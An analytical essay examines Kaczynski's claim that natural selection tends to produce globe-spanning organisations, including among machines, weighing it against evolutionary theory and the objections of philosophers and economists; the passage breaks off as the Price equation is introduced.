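# Does natural selection favour globe-spanning systems, and would it do so among machines?

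## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023), an American mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs, later wrote in prison about the forces that shape large societies. He applied Darwin's theory of natural selection to nations, companies, churches and any other system that tends to keep itself going. He argued that once transport and communication are fast enough to cover the whole world, selection will produce some systems that operate worldwide, and that it would continue to do so if machines replaced people.

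In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2020) claimed that natural selection in modern times tends to produce some "self-propagating human groups whose operations span the entire globe". He added that this tendency would hold "even if human beings are some day replaced by machines or other entities". Both claims are part of Proposition 6, one of seven in a chapter on why he thought technological society will destroy itself.

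By writing "some", Kaczynski committed himself only to the existence of global systems, not to the claim that every group strives to become one. He addressed the concentration of power in a few of them separately, in Proposition 7. In this proposition he also said what would follow if machines replaced people, without predicting that they will. He reasoned that his argument depends on the general properties of such systems, not on anything specific to human beings.

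As confirmation, Kaczynski pointed to superpowers, corporations, political movements, religions and criminal networks that already operate worldwide. These examples show that global systems exist, which hardly anyone doubts, but not that selection produced them. A company that sells on every continent would belong on the list even if it got there because its directors planned it and governments opened their markets.

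### The author

Kaczynski was an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley until 1969, when he abruptly left academic life, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*. He built a cabin near Lincoln, Montana, and lived there without electricity or indoor plumbing. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or delivered bombs, most of them aimed at university staff, airlines and scientists. The first bomb injured a security guard at Northwestern University on 25 May 1978, according to Time's *The Unabomber* (2013). The first death came in 1985, when the owner of a computer store opened a box that held a bomb of nails and splinters. A&E's *Ted Kaczynski* counts this attack as the twelfth of sixteen. In all he killed three people and injured 23 by the usual count, or 24 according to the FBI.

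In 1995 Kaczynski threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The New York Times and The Washington Post published it that September. His brother David read it and approached the FBI through a lawyer, and agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin in April 1996. He received four life sentences in 1998 and died in custody in June 2023.

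Kaczynski called for a revolution to bring down industrial civilisation, based on his arguments about technology. Proposition 6 does not entail that conclusion, because it is a claim about what selection tends to produce, not about what anyone ought to do. His crimes are not evidence for or against the proposition.

### From essay to book

Kaczynski's essay of 21 July 2011, *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, contains all seven propositions in nearly their final wording. It became Chapter Two of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which Fitch & Madison published in 2016, with a second edition in 2020. In the preface to the second edition, Kaczynski lists four changes he thought moderately important, all of which concern other chapters. He had already written about natural selection in an October 2004 letter to the philosopher David Skrbina, which the book cites.

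Kaczynski made a few changes relevant to the claim between the 2011 essay and the 2020 book. He added churches to his list of examples and changed the smallest unit in his account of tribal life from the individual to the nuclear family. More important, in the essay he says without qualification that selection will continue to produce or maintain global systems after people are gone, whereas in the book he says this will happen only for as long as rapid worldwide transport and communication remain available. This condition makes the claim safer and also harder to refute. If the world's networks failed and its largest organisations broke up, that would count against the earlier wording but not the later one.

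### Self-propagating systems and their parts

Kaczynski used "self-propagating system" to mean any system that tends to promote its own survival and propagation. A system can propagate either by giving rise to new systems that share some of its attributes, as a bacterium does when it divides, or by increasing its own size or power without limit. An empire that kept annexing its neighbours would therefore qualify even if it never founded another state, although a biologist would ordinarily say that it had grown but not reproduced.

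Living organisms are the clearest examples, and groups of them, such as wolf packs and honeybee hives, also qualify. Kaczynski was most concerned with human groups, including nations, corporations, labour unions, churches and political parties. He also included groups with no clear boundary or formal organisation, such as schools of thought, social networks and subcultures.

No one in the group has to intend the result. Wolves do not set out to perpetuate the pack, and Kaczynski saw no reason why a human group should need members who set out to perpetuate it. He did not think competition required intent either. Plants have no wish to compete, yet the kinds that survive and spread most effectively tend to replace the others, and he used "competition" to mean only that replacement. He could therefore extend the argument to machines without first settling whether a machine can want anything.

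Kaczynski needed two further terms because one self-propagating system can contain others. If A is a functioning part of B, A is a subsystem of B and B is a supersystem of A. Among hunter-gatherers, a nuclear family belongs to a band, and the band often belongs to a tribe. The family is then a subsystem of both the band and the tribe, and all three are self-propagating systems, each with its own tendency to persist. A global system (his term is "global self-prop system") is a self-propagating system that operates across the globe, and it ordinarily contains a great many self-propagating subsystems.

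He did not say how much presence counts as spanning the globe. The closest he came to a test was his remark that a system can work effectively across a region only if it can promptly get information from every part of it and act there promptly. A multinational company with a head office meets this condition fairly easily. A religion whose congregations share a scripture but answer to no common authority is a harder case, though he includes global religions among his examples.

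### Natural selection in three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote the summary of natural selection that biologists and philosophers cite most often, according to *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007). *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's scheme to three conditions: the members of a population differ from one another (variation), members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that affect survival and reproduction (heredity). While all three hold, the make-up of the population will change.

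Lewontin's article includes a very simple example from an experiment by Spiegelman and his colleagues. They mixed the building blocks of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, which supplied variation. Each copy then served as a template and passed on its peculiarities, which supplied heredity. When the mixture also contained a chemical that hinders copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes and was therefore fitter. At those rates, a mutant that started as one molecule in a hundred would make up half of the mixture after about 26 minutes. This advantage depended on the environment, as fitness always does. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant's share would have stayed the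 same.

The three conditions don't require genes. Lewontin noted that inheritance through culture would serve as well, and that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Scarcity is not essential either. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still increase its share. Kaczynski's claim that selection operates wherever there are self-propagating systems therefore resembles Lewontin's, but Lewontin's entities reproduce, while some of Kaczynski's only grow. Nor can a definition settle whether nations or firms meet the three conditions. In 1970 Lewontin remarked that biologists readily accepted selection on units other than the individual organism despite having so little direct evidence for it.

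Even when the conditions hold, a population does not always change. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a population in which tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but their offspring are slightly shorter than they are. The two effects can cancel, leaving the population unchanged. A trait may therefore help its bearers reproduce and still not spread, because their offspring do not fully inherit it.

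### What the principle leaves open

Kaczynski's principle of natural selection was roughly that the systems with the traits best suited to survival and propagation tend to survive and propagate better than other systems. He immediately added that this is "an obvious tautology", useful only for drawing attention to things one might otherwise overlook.

This is an old difficulty with the phrase "survival of the fittest", which Herbert Spencer coined in 1864. If the fittest are by definition those that survive, the phrase has no content. Many philosophers answer that fitness is a propensity, like the tendency of a fair coin to land heads about half the time. *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the example of an organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten. On this view, its fitness is its expected number of offspring, five, even if it dies childless. Fitness can then explain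 success rather than being another name for it. The fitter type may also lose by chance, an effect that biologists call drift.

This repair helps the general principle more than it helps Proposition 6. Neither the tautology nor the improved version implies that a worldwide system is fitter than one confined to a valley. Most living things are small and local and have done very well. To get from selection to global systems, Kaczynski needed the factual premise that wide reach gives at least some systems an advantage in surviving and propagating, and everything distinctive in Proposition 6 depends on it.

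### The author's own caveats

Kaczynski thought most of the book reasonably solid, but at the start of Chapter Two he warned that he was going "out on a limb" in his assumptions and inferences, and he accepted that a rational reader might disagree. He wrote that he could not prove his propositions, but offered them as intuitively plausible and consistent with what we observe of organisms and human organisations.

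He was prepared to assert outright that anyone who wants to foresee the development of modern society must attend to problems of this kind, and that his assumptions and inferences are reasonably accurate for large, complex societies up to the present. The second assertion does not cover the claim about machines, which concerns the future and a different sort of system. By his own account, then, the two halves of Proposition 6 are not equally certain, though he stated them with equal confidence in the proposition itself.

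Kaczynski also distinguished his view from Social Darwinism, the largely defunct doctrine that the winners of a competitive struggle are better human beings than the losers. Successful businessmen once used it to present their wealth as proof of merit. Kaczynski said that he was only describing the part selection plays in the development of societies, not praising the winners. There is little reason to doubt this, since he expected the competition among global systems to end in disaster. The disclaimer was a footnote in 2011, and he had moved it to the opening pages by the time of the book.

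### How philosophers have approached him

Academic philosophers have mostly ignored Kaczynski's ideas. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), Ole Martin Moen could find only one other philosopher who had discussed them in any detail. This was Skrbina, who had corresponded with Kaczynski for years and was very sympathetic to him, though not to his calls for violence. Moen recognised the danger of rewarding a bomber with attention, but went ahead because the ideas were already widely known and he thought it worse for them to circulate without careful criticism. He added that merely moving someone to violence does not show that an idea is intellectually worthless.

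Moen mainly criticises the ethics of Kaczynski's argument. Kaczynski counted the harms of technology but not its benefits. He also held that people without modern technology can accept disease stoically, but did not allow that people who suffer under industry can find the same consolation. Moen finds these standards implausible and notes that Kaczynski never argued for them. Without them, the case for destroying industrial society fails.

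This does not affect Proposition 6, which is a claim about what happens, not about what is good. Moen accepts something close to its starting point, that technological progress is an arms race in which a group that holds back gives an advantage to those that do not. He also notes that two prominent defenders of human enhancement, Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, have come to share some of Kaczynski's worries, though they propose quite different remedies: research on the gravest risks, stronger institutions and closer international cooperation.

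One of Moen's objections applies beyond ethics. Kaczynski spent the first chapter of his book arguing that no society can accurately predict its own behaviour over any considerable time, yet, as Moen points out, he was sure that humanity faces only a couple of possible futures. The same objection could be made to Proposition 6. Kaczynski can fairly answer that a tendency may be predictable even when individual cases are not. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. But that estimate relies on having thousands of customers, and there is only one world in which global systems can arise.

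## How does the argument reach global scale, and what must it assume?

Kaczynski set out his theory in seven numbered propositions, with a paragraph or two in support of each. Propositions 1, 4, 5 and 6 lead from natural selection to the existence of global systems, and Proposition 7 adds that these systems will hold most of the world's power. He needed Propositions 2 and 3, on short-sightedness and dependence, mainly for his further conclusion that competition among global systems will wreck the world.

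### Short-sightedness and dependence

According to Proposition 1, self-propagating systems will arise in any sufficiently rich environment, and selection will give them increasingly complex and subtle means of surviving and spreading. Kaczynski did not say how rich the environment has to be. His models for this complexity were products of evolution such as the human eye and immune system, and he thought selection could build equally intricate arrangements into human groups.

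Proposition 2 starts from the fact that the systems best suited to survive the next five years may not be those best suited to survive the next two hundred. Suppose several small, rival kingdoms share a forested region. A kingdom that clears more land grows more food, supports more people and raises a larger army. A kingdom that spares its trees for the future falls behind, and its stronger neighbours eliminate it. In the end only reckless kingdoms remain, the forest is gone, and they all collapse. Kaczynski concluded that, in the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate gains and largely ignore later consequences.

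The example works because war comes before the ecological damage takes effect. Suppose a reckless kingdom clears 4 per cent of its original forest each year and a careful one clears 1 per cent. After ten years the reckless kingdom has cleared 40 per cent and its neighbour only 10, so if the reckless kingdom attacks then, it will probably win. But if mountains keep the two apart for thirty years, the reckless kingdom will have had no trees for five years, while the careful one will still have 70 per cent of its forest. Proposition 2 therefore holds only where rivals meet before the damage weakens the one that caused it, which Kaczynski assumed is usually the case.

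No one has to be greedy or stupid for this to happen. By "foresight" he meant any behaviour that provides for the future, whether or not anybody thinks ahead. Vertebrates that moved on to land could have kept their gills in case they had to return to the water. But gills take resources to maintain, so the animals that lost them did better, and whales now drown if they stay under too long.

In a note, Kaczynski suggested that something like the forest example, though more complicated, probably happened among the ancient Maya. He thought such competition probably contributed to the collapse of their Classic civilisation and may have been the most important cause, though he doubted it was the only one. He also admitted that "clean" historical examples are hard to find because the causes of historical events are complex and open to dispute, and that the Maya illustrate this very well.

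He offered further cases in an appendix. The closest to the forest kingdoms comes from the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc, who argued that a group that outgrows its food supply can send more warriors against a neighbour that lives within its means, and take its land. LeBlanc conceded that this was oversimplified. Another case is the American lenders who offered risky "subprime" home loans before the financial crisis of 2007. Kaczynski thought competition had forced them to take these risks. Yet he accepted that Fannie Mae, a giant government-sponsored mortgage company, could have stayed out of the market and survived, and he wrote only that "we can imagine" many smaller private lenders would have failed if they had done the same. The crash ruined plenty of reckless lenders, but he did not give the figures Proposition 2 needs, on cautious lenders that the boom had already driven out of business.

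Kaczynski was pessimistic about environmental reform for the same reason. *The Unabomber's Ethics* explains that he thought a group that restricted itself to renewable energy would fall behind and leave more fossil fuel for its competitors.

Proposition 3, which Kaczynski called a corollary of Proposition 2, is that subsystems tend to become dependent on their supersystem and on the conditions within it. Preparing for the supersystem's collapse uses up resources, so while it lasts, a rival that doesn't prepare will do better. Domestic sheep, for example, would soon fall to predators if people stopped protecting them. He also cited nations' dependence on trade. By the end of the First World War, the British blockade had brought Germany to the verge of starvation. He thought German submarines would have starved Britain in either world war if the British had not defeated them with American help.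 He asked readers to apply Proposition 3 with common sense, since a labour union might well outlive the federation it belongs to, though not industrial society.

### From limited reach to global reach

Proposition 4 is the least controversial. The parts of a system must be able to exchange information and help in time, so transport and communication limit how large a region it can cover. Kaczynski noted that the speed required depends on the system. A band of hunter-gatherers may stay well enough informed by visiting parts of its territory once a year, whereas an advanced technological society needs almost instant communication.

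He gave no formula, but the limit is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose an empire must get troops to a revolt within *T* days of its start, and that news travels *m* miles a day and troops *a* miles a day. If the revolt is *r* miles from the capital, the news takes *r*/*m* days to arrive and the troops take *r*/*a* days to march there. The empire can therefore hold only places where *r*/*m* + *r*/*a* is at most *T*. If couriers cover 100 miles a day, troops march 15, and the empire has 60 days, its limit is about 780 miles. Faster communication extends the reach of some systems far more than others. A telegraph that delivers the news instantly raises the empire's limit only to 900 miles, because the troops are no faster, but a bank that has to send only instructions could now operate at any distance the wires reach.

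The limit applies only to systems whose parts have to act together. A plant species can spread across a continent without its members communicating, and so can a religious belief if each convert passes it on to the next. Kaczynski counted schools of thought and subcultures as self-propagating systems, and these could spread very widely at walking pace, given enough time. Proposition 4 is plausible for armies, governments and companies, but not for everything his definition includes.

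Most of the argument rests on Proposition 5, which Kaczynski introduced with the words "Human experience suggests". It joins two claims with "in other words". The first is that transport and communication impose the most important limit on the reach of human groups, and the only consistent one. The second is that selection tends to produce some groups whose reach approaches this limit. The second claim does not follow from the first, because every group could stay well short of the limit unless something drives groups to expand. Kaczynski took it for granted that selection does.

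Kaczynski's evidence is that territories have grown with the means of travel, from small ones held by peoples on foot to empires with roads and relays of messengers. He thought the old empires probably stopped growing, and in many cases broke up, because they had reached the limit set by their means of travel. But if empires at that limit tend to break up, somewhat smaller ones should last longer, and selection for survival would favour empires that stop growing before they reach it. Selection for growth might still push some empires to the limit. Kaczynski's definition of a self-propagating system includes both survival and growth, but he did not explain which would prevail when they conflict.

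He also qualified the claim about limits in a note, accepting that organisational factors, such as the development of a bureaucracy, had helped to determine the maximum size of pre-industrial empires. He maintained that, at any given level of organisation, empires tended to grow as large as transport and communication allowed. If he is right, the maximum depends on organisation as well as on transport and communication, so faster travel alone might leave even the largest systems well short of spanning the globe.

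People and goods can now travel quickly between any two parts of the world, and messages almost instantly, so the largest region a group can cover is the entire globe. Kaczynski therefore concluded in Proposition 6 that selection will tend to produce some groups that cover it. However, the historical evidence for Proposition 5 comes from periods when slow travel limited how far groups could spread. Now that travel is fast, other things may limit them, such as differences of language and law, hostile governments or the difficulty of managing a very large organisation. These limits would have been hard to see in earlier periods, because slow transport usually stopped groups first. The historical pattern may therefore not hold at global scale.

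### The modest and strong readings

The argument can be read as supporting either a modest conclusion, that some global systems will exist (Proposition 6), or a strong one, that a few of them will hold most of the world's power (Proposition 7). Readers can easily take evidence for the modest conclusion as support for the strong one.

The modest conclusion could be true even if selection played no part. Suppose a million firms each serve one town, and every year each firm tosses a coin. Heads doubles the number of towns it serves, and tails closes it. After ten years about 977 firms will be left, each serving 1,024 towns. The survivors were no better at anything than the firms that closed, so this is drift, not selection, though someone who saw only the survivors could easily think otherwise. Governments could also found a worldwide organisation by treaty, which would be global from its first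 day without having outcompeted anyone.

To show that selection was responsible, one would have to compare groups that differ in reach but are otherwise similar, and find that those with wider reach survive or grow better. A list of today's global organisations leaves out the groups that expanded and failed, and those that stayed small and did well.

To reach the strong conclusion, Kaczynski reasoned that selection among global systems will favour the most powerful, which will eliminate or subjugate the weaker ones. Small systems may keep some autonomy if they are too numerous or too subtle for the dominant ones to notice, but each will influence only a narrow sphere. He expected dozens, or possibly hundreds, of plausible contenders for world domination.

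Kaczynski anticipated the objection that many small systems could band together against the large ones. He answered that a coalition with worldwide influence would itself be a global system. That is true by his definition, but it makes Proposition 7 much harder to refute. If ten thousand towns formed a league and took power from the largest corporations, most people would say that power had become less concentrated, but Kaczynski could count the league as one more global system.

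John Jacobi, a former political associate of Kaczynski, thought that few if any of the propositions were even debatable. In a review of the book, he compared Proposition 7 to the findings of *The Network of Global Corporate Control*. By his account, the study identified a bow-tie-shaped structure of transnational corporations that manage or strongly influence the rest of the financial network. This is evidence that corporate power is concentrated, but it does not show that selection concentrated it or that corporations hold more power than governments.

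### The unstated premises

The argument that selection produces global systems, and that a few of these end up with most of the power, depends on at least five assumptions that the propositions do not state outright.

1. Systems differ in reach, and the differences last. If a company that expands in one decade is as likely as any other to shrink in the next, selection has nothing to work on. Strictly speaking, what must last is whatever makes a system expand, such as a habit of buying up rivals or a creed that requires its followers to seek converts.

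2. Greater reach helps a system to survive or grow. It can bring more customers, soldiers and raw materials, and some protection against a disaster in any one place. It can also bring more enemies and longer supply lines. Kaczynski did not weigh these costs against the benefits, though he remarked elsewhere in the chapter that species with a few large individuals are more vulnerable to extinction than species with many small ones.

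3. No limit other than transport and communication consistently restricts reach. If another limit usually takes effect first, faster travel will make little difference to the size of the largest systems.

4. Rivals compete for the same things. The forest kingdoms all want the same land, so one can gain only at the expense of another. A worldwide church and a worldwide shipping company want mostly different things, and both can prosper.

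5. There are enough systems, and there is enough time, for selection to act. Where competitors are few, luck can easily outweigh fitness, and Kaczynski himself expected selection to work poorly among a handful of giants.

Premise 1 supplies variation and heredity, two of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and premise 2 supplies the third, differential fitness. Premise 3 is necessary because the argument predicts both that systems' traits will change and how far the systems will spread. A faster-growing type can increase its share even when resources are plentiful, so proposition 6 does not need premise 4. Proposition 7 does need it, because the strong have little reason to eliminate or subjugate the weak unless the weak have, or could threaten, something the strong want.

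### Is the argument only a tautology?

Kaczynski conceded that his principle of selection is a tautology. If the seven propositions only restated it, no evidence could count against them, and they would give no reason to expect one future over another. He introduced them in his 2011 essay without addressing this worry, but in the book he added that they "are not tautologies".

One way to check is to ask whether each proposition could be false even if the principle of selection is true.

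| Proposition | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Rich environments produce increasingly sophisticated systems | Systems in rich environments stay simple indefinitely |
| 2. Selection favours short-term advantage | Systems that restrain themselves regularly beat those that do not, even in the short term |
| 3. Subsystems become dependent on their supersystem | Subsystems usually keep the ability to live on their own |
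| 4. Transport and communication limit reach | Organisations act effectively in places they cannot reach in time |
| 5. Some groups approach that limit | The largest groups stay far below the limit for long periods |
| 6. Selection now tends to produce global systems | Wider reach gives no group an advantage, despite fast worldwide transport |
| 7. Power gathers in a few global systems | Global systems exist, but most power stays with local and national ones |

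None of these outcomes contradicts the principle, so he was right that the propositions add something to it. Proposition 4 adds little beyond the fact that messages and vehicles take time to travel. Proposition 5 adds the most, because it specifies a limit and a force that pushes groups towards it. Most of what Proposition 6 adds comes from Proposition 5 and the observation that transport and communication are now fast.

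Proposition 2 is trivial if "short-term advantage" means whatever helps a system to survive in the short term, because selection then favours it by definition. It is substantive only if it means that concern for the future usually puts a system at a disadvantage now, and that this disadvantage is large enough to decide which systems survive. This may be true of forest kingdoms, but it would be false of a company whose reputation for careful work attracts customers straight away.

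The tautology can also return when someone applies the theory to a particular case. Kaczynski argued in his appendix that European troops usually defeated the warriors of less industrialised societies in pitched battles because centuries of warfare had selected for cultural traits that produce good soldiers. He did not identify the traits, and he inferred their existence largely from the victories they were supposed to explain, which is the old difficulty with "survival of the fittest". To avoid this circularity, he would have had to name a trait in advance and show that armies with it won more often.

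### From global competition to catastrophe

Kaczynski argued that a small number of extremely powerful systems will dominate the world (Proposition 7) and will compete for power in the short term with little regard for the consequences (Proposition 2). They and everything else on Earth will have come to depend on conditions staying within the limits in which complex life evolved (Proposition 3). He found it extremely difficult to imagine that such competitors, with modern technology, would not push conditions far beyond those limits. If they did, he thought the more complex systems on Earth, including complex organisms, would have almost no chance of surviving.

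He drew a second argument from research on industrial accidents, including the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. A chemical plant is most likely to break down catastrophically when it is both highly complex, so that small disturbances can have unpredictable effects, and tightly coupled, so that a failure in one part spreads quickly to the others. The world has long been complex, he argued, and rapid transport and communication have now made it tightly coupled. He suggested that civilisations destroying themselves could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations although many people think there should be some within range.

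In *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that most large competitors spend a good deal on preparing for rare disasters. He added that events in one part of the world have affected the others for centuries, during which the world economy has grown enormously and has never fallen by half. By his reckoning, total collapse would take at least thirty halvings, which would shrink the economy to about a billionth of its size. Kaczynski could fairly reply that instant communication and modern technology are too recent for earlier centuries to be much of a guide, but that also leaves him with very little evidence of his own. Hanson thought the theory should be easy to test in small, complex systems of competitors, and knew of no test that supported it.

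Kaczynski considered the Pacific island of Tikopia after his correspondent David Skrbina suggested that an isolated island might serve as a model of the Earth. Tikopia covers 1.8 square miles and had about 1,300 inhabitants. Its settlers devastated the island's ecology over their first 800 years, but the islanders then adopted new ways of producing food and avoided economic collapse for roughly another 2,000 years. On at least two occasions, wars exterminated entire clans.

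Kaczynski answered that the theory does not apply to Tikopia, because the islanders had no advanced technology and their society was not highly complex, tightly coupled, or "rich" enough for strong new rivals to keep arising. The point about technology is reasonable, since people with bows and arrows can do only limited damage to an island. The appeal to richness is weaker, because he never specified how rich an environment must be and could dismiss almost any inconvenient case this way.

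The catastrophe Kaczynski predicted does not follow from Proposition 6 alone. Proposition 6 would be true in a world where selection had produced several thousand global companies, churches and scientific societies, none especially powerful, while national governments kept the peace, yet nothing would be tearing that world apart. To predict catastrophe, Kaczynski also had to assume that a few global systems will hold most of the power, that they will ignore the long term, that their rivalry can destroy the conditions on which complex life depends, and that neither an agreement nor a single victor will end the danger. A reader can reject any of these assumptions and still accept Proposition 6. In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson questioned whether world-spanning competitors would destroy civilisation, but not whether they can exist.

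## Can nations, companies and movements undergo natural selection?

Kaczynski believed that natural selection acts on empires and corporations as well as on wolves and honeybees. A biologist can count a wolf's cubs and say which traits they inherited from her, but it is harder to say what counts as an empire's offspring or which traits they inherited. If organisations do not meet the conditions for selection, global systems may still appear, but Kaczynski's reason for expecting them would fail.

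### Variation, inheritance and offspring

Nations, companies and movements easily meet the first of Lewontin's three conditions, variation. States differ in their taxes, armies and laws, companies in their products and methods, and religions in their doctrines and how actively they seek converts. All three also differ in reach. Some last longer than others, but this counts as a difference in fitness only when their own traits explain it.

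Lewontin applied his scheme to groups by replacing the individual with a population, and the individual's traits with the mix of traits among the population's members. Selection then means that some populations come to make up a larger share of the species.

Inheritance is harder to establish. New officials learn a state's procedures from the old ones, employees train their replacements, and children learn prayers from their parents, so an organisation can keep its character for longer than anyone lives. But this is continuity within one organisation, like a woman keeping the same eye colour all her life. Lewontin's condition is that offspring resemble their parents, and nobody can apply it until they decide what counts as an organisation's offspring.

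The best candidates for a religion's offspring are the congregations its missionaries start and the sects that break away. A company can open subsidiaries, sell franchises or turn a division into a separate firm. States occasionally divide, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, when fifteen countries replaced it. More often, an institution descends from several others. India's constitution of 1950 owes much to British rule, but its drafters also borrowed from Ireland and the United States. The founders of a new company may bring methods from several former employers, and a merger reverses reproduction by turning two firms into one.

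In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2020) says that inheritance requires influence to run one way, from ancestor to descendant, and that it must be possible to say who influenced whom and how strongly. He describes two colleagues who work out a theory by sending drafts and comments back and forth. Each changes the other's mind several times, so neither is the parent, and no one can count either's "offspring". Rival companies that watch and copy each other for years are in the same position. The sounds of a native language are inherited more like genes, because children pick them up early, without debate, and rarely change them afterwards.

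In an essay in *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) argued that some cultural cases resemble genetic evolution much more than others, and that this makes a single Darwinian theory of culture much less likely. Kaczynski's self-propagating systems probably vary in the same way. A restaurant chain that builds every outlet from one manual has something like parents and offspring, but a school of thought has almost nothing like them.

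### Replicators and interactors

The biologist Richard Dawkins distinguished between replicators, which make copies of themselves, and vehicles, which carry them. A gene is a replicator, and the hare that carries it is a vehicle. The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor" to "vehicle". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, he meant an entity that deals with its environment "as a cohesive whole" in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. Foxes catch slow hares more often than fast ones, so genes for speed become more common. Selection acts directly on the hares, but the genes last over many generations.

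Dawkins also thought that culture might have its own replicators, which he called memes. The examples in *Universal Darwinism and Human History* are songs and fashions that people copy from one another. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) draws on the evolutionary economics of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, and treats habits and routines as the replicators and the firm as the interactor. For example, if a shop's restocking routine leaves its shelves badly stocked and customers desert it, the whole firm closes and the routine becomes rarer.

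Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz doubted that organisations form Darwinian populations. Dollimore replied that they had overlooked the distinction between replicators and interactors, and that organisations can form such populations if one specifies how inheritance works. On this account, a firm's routines can spread to other firms, so the firm does not need offspring.

That preserves the case for selection in business but weakens the link to global systems. Double-entry bookkeeping spread from Italian merchants to businesses all over the world without any of those merchants' firms having to become global. Even when a bank fails, its former clerks can take its methods to many rivals. Selection among routines would favour global firms only if some routines spread better when the firms using them operate over a larger area.

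### From clear cases to marginal ones

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used the term "Darwinian population" for any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. He thought it a mistake to ask simply whether something evolves this way, and, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he placed Darwinian populations on a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones. Populations near the paradigm end can evolve complex, useful new structures, while those at the marginal end undergo something like selection, but with much smaller results.

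Where a population belongs depends on, among other things, how much its members vary, how faithfully they pass on their traits, how far one member's success comes at another's expense, and how far their success depends on what they are like rather than where they are. Nations do poorly on the last measure. The English Channel, for example, has protected Britain from invasion for centuries, and no other country could inherit it.

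In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) used three more measurements for collectives, meaning things whose parts can reproduce on their own. Burian, who reviewed the book, lists them as the bottleneck between generations, the specialisation of some parts for reproduction, and the integration of the whole. Humans score high on all three. Each of us begins as a single cell, so a mutation in that cell reaches every part of the body. Only eggs and sperm give rise to the next generation, and our organs cannot live apart. Godfrey-Smith contrasts such cases with a buffalo herd that grows and then splits, where it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have.

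Most organisations are more like the herd. When a company turns a division of 5,000 people into a separate firm, there is no bottleneck, because each employee arrives with habits already formed. An improvement in one office may never reach the rest. Companies also don't usually reserve reproduction for a special part, since almost any group of employees can leave and found a competitor. Many companies, like armies, are well integrated, but subcultures and schools of thought are not.

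It also matters which things belong to the same population. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of clear cases of Darwinian populations. By this standard, rival shipping companies could form a population, but a shipping company and a church could not. Kaczynski put all self-propagating systems into a single argument, but selection would have to work separately within each kind. It might favour wide reach among banks and not among churches or states.

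### Selection by growth or persistence

The hardest part of the question is whether selection can act on systems that grow or persist without reproducing, because these are the systems Kaczynski most wanted to explain.

Plants raise the same difficulty. Godfrey-Smith describes the quaking aspen, in which what look like hundreds or thousands of separate trees can all grow from one root system. Strawberries send out runners that take root as new plants. Some botanists regard each case as the growth of one individual. Daniel Janzen went further and proposed that all the dandelions descended asexually from one seed are a single large tree without a trunk. On this view, a field filling with dandelions shows growth rather than reproduction, and a thousand franchised restaurants are one very large restaurant.

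The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues that growth and persistence can be enough for natural selection. If fitness depended only on offspring, an aspen that covered a hillside for thousands of years but rarely set seed would count as unfit. He therefore defines fitness by how well a lineage persists. His paper *Ecosystem Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction* applies this to communities and ecosystems, which have no clear offspring but whose make-up can change adaptively as some parts outlast others. An empire fits this description well, with provinces, armies and bureaus as its parts.

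Bourrat, in *From survivors to replicators*, used computer models to show that selection can occur without heredity or reproduction. For example, suppose that 500 fragile empires each have a 20 per cent risk of collapse every decade, while 500 sturdy ones each have a 5 per cent risk. After a century, about 54 fragile empires and 299 sturdy ones will remain. The sturdy share will have risen from 50 to about 85 per cent without any new empires appearing. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) compares processes of this kind with ordinary Darwinian selection.

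Lewontin took the stricter view. He wrote that, at the origin of life, there was no reproduction or heredity until a molecule could serve as a template for its own production, and so natural selection was impossible before then. In the biochemist Alexander Oparin's theory, selection began later, with droplets that absorbed material, grew and divided at rates that depended on their composition.

This is more than a question of definition, because persistence can only sort what already exists. If the thousand empires went on for a thousand years with no newcomers, about three would be left, and none would have an ability that no empire had at the start. Suppose governing the whole globe takes three separate innovations, each found in one empire in a hundred. If they arise independently, only one empire in a million will have all three. Where successful forms multiply, the first innovation becomes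 common, so the second has far more chances to appear alongside it. Bourrat accepts that complex adaptations such as the eye depend on reproduction and heredity, but thinks both can evolve in populations that begin without them.

In Proposition 1, Kaczynski expected human groups to develop arrangements as intricate as the eye and the immune system. Selection by persistence alone gives little reason to expect that. Proposition 6 requires only that systems with wide reach become more common or more dominant, which differences in growth or survival could in principle cause.

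Growth can also come very close to reproduction. Godfrey-Smith argues that a strawberry's runners meet the conditions for Darwinian change if the plants they produce vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass on their differences. Even if this is not quite reproduction, he writes, "reproduction-like processes are enough". A bank that opens branches, each of which trains the staff of the next, fits the same description. If some branches are better at founding distant branches, and the new ones share this ability, selection could spread the bank around the world, though the population of branches is the thing that evolves. An empire that becomes richer without adding parts that resemble one another is a much weaker case.

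### What the Price equation separates

The population geneticist George Price found a way to split any change in the average of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. One version of his equation is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w,z) + E(wΔz)

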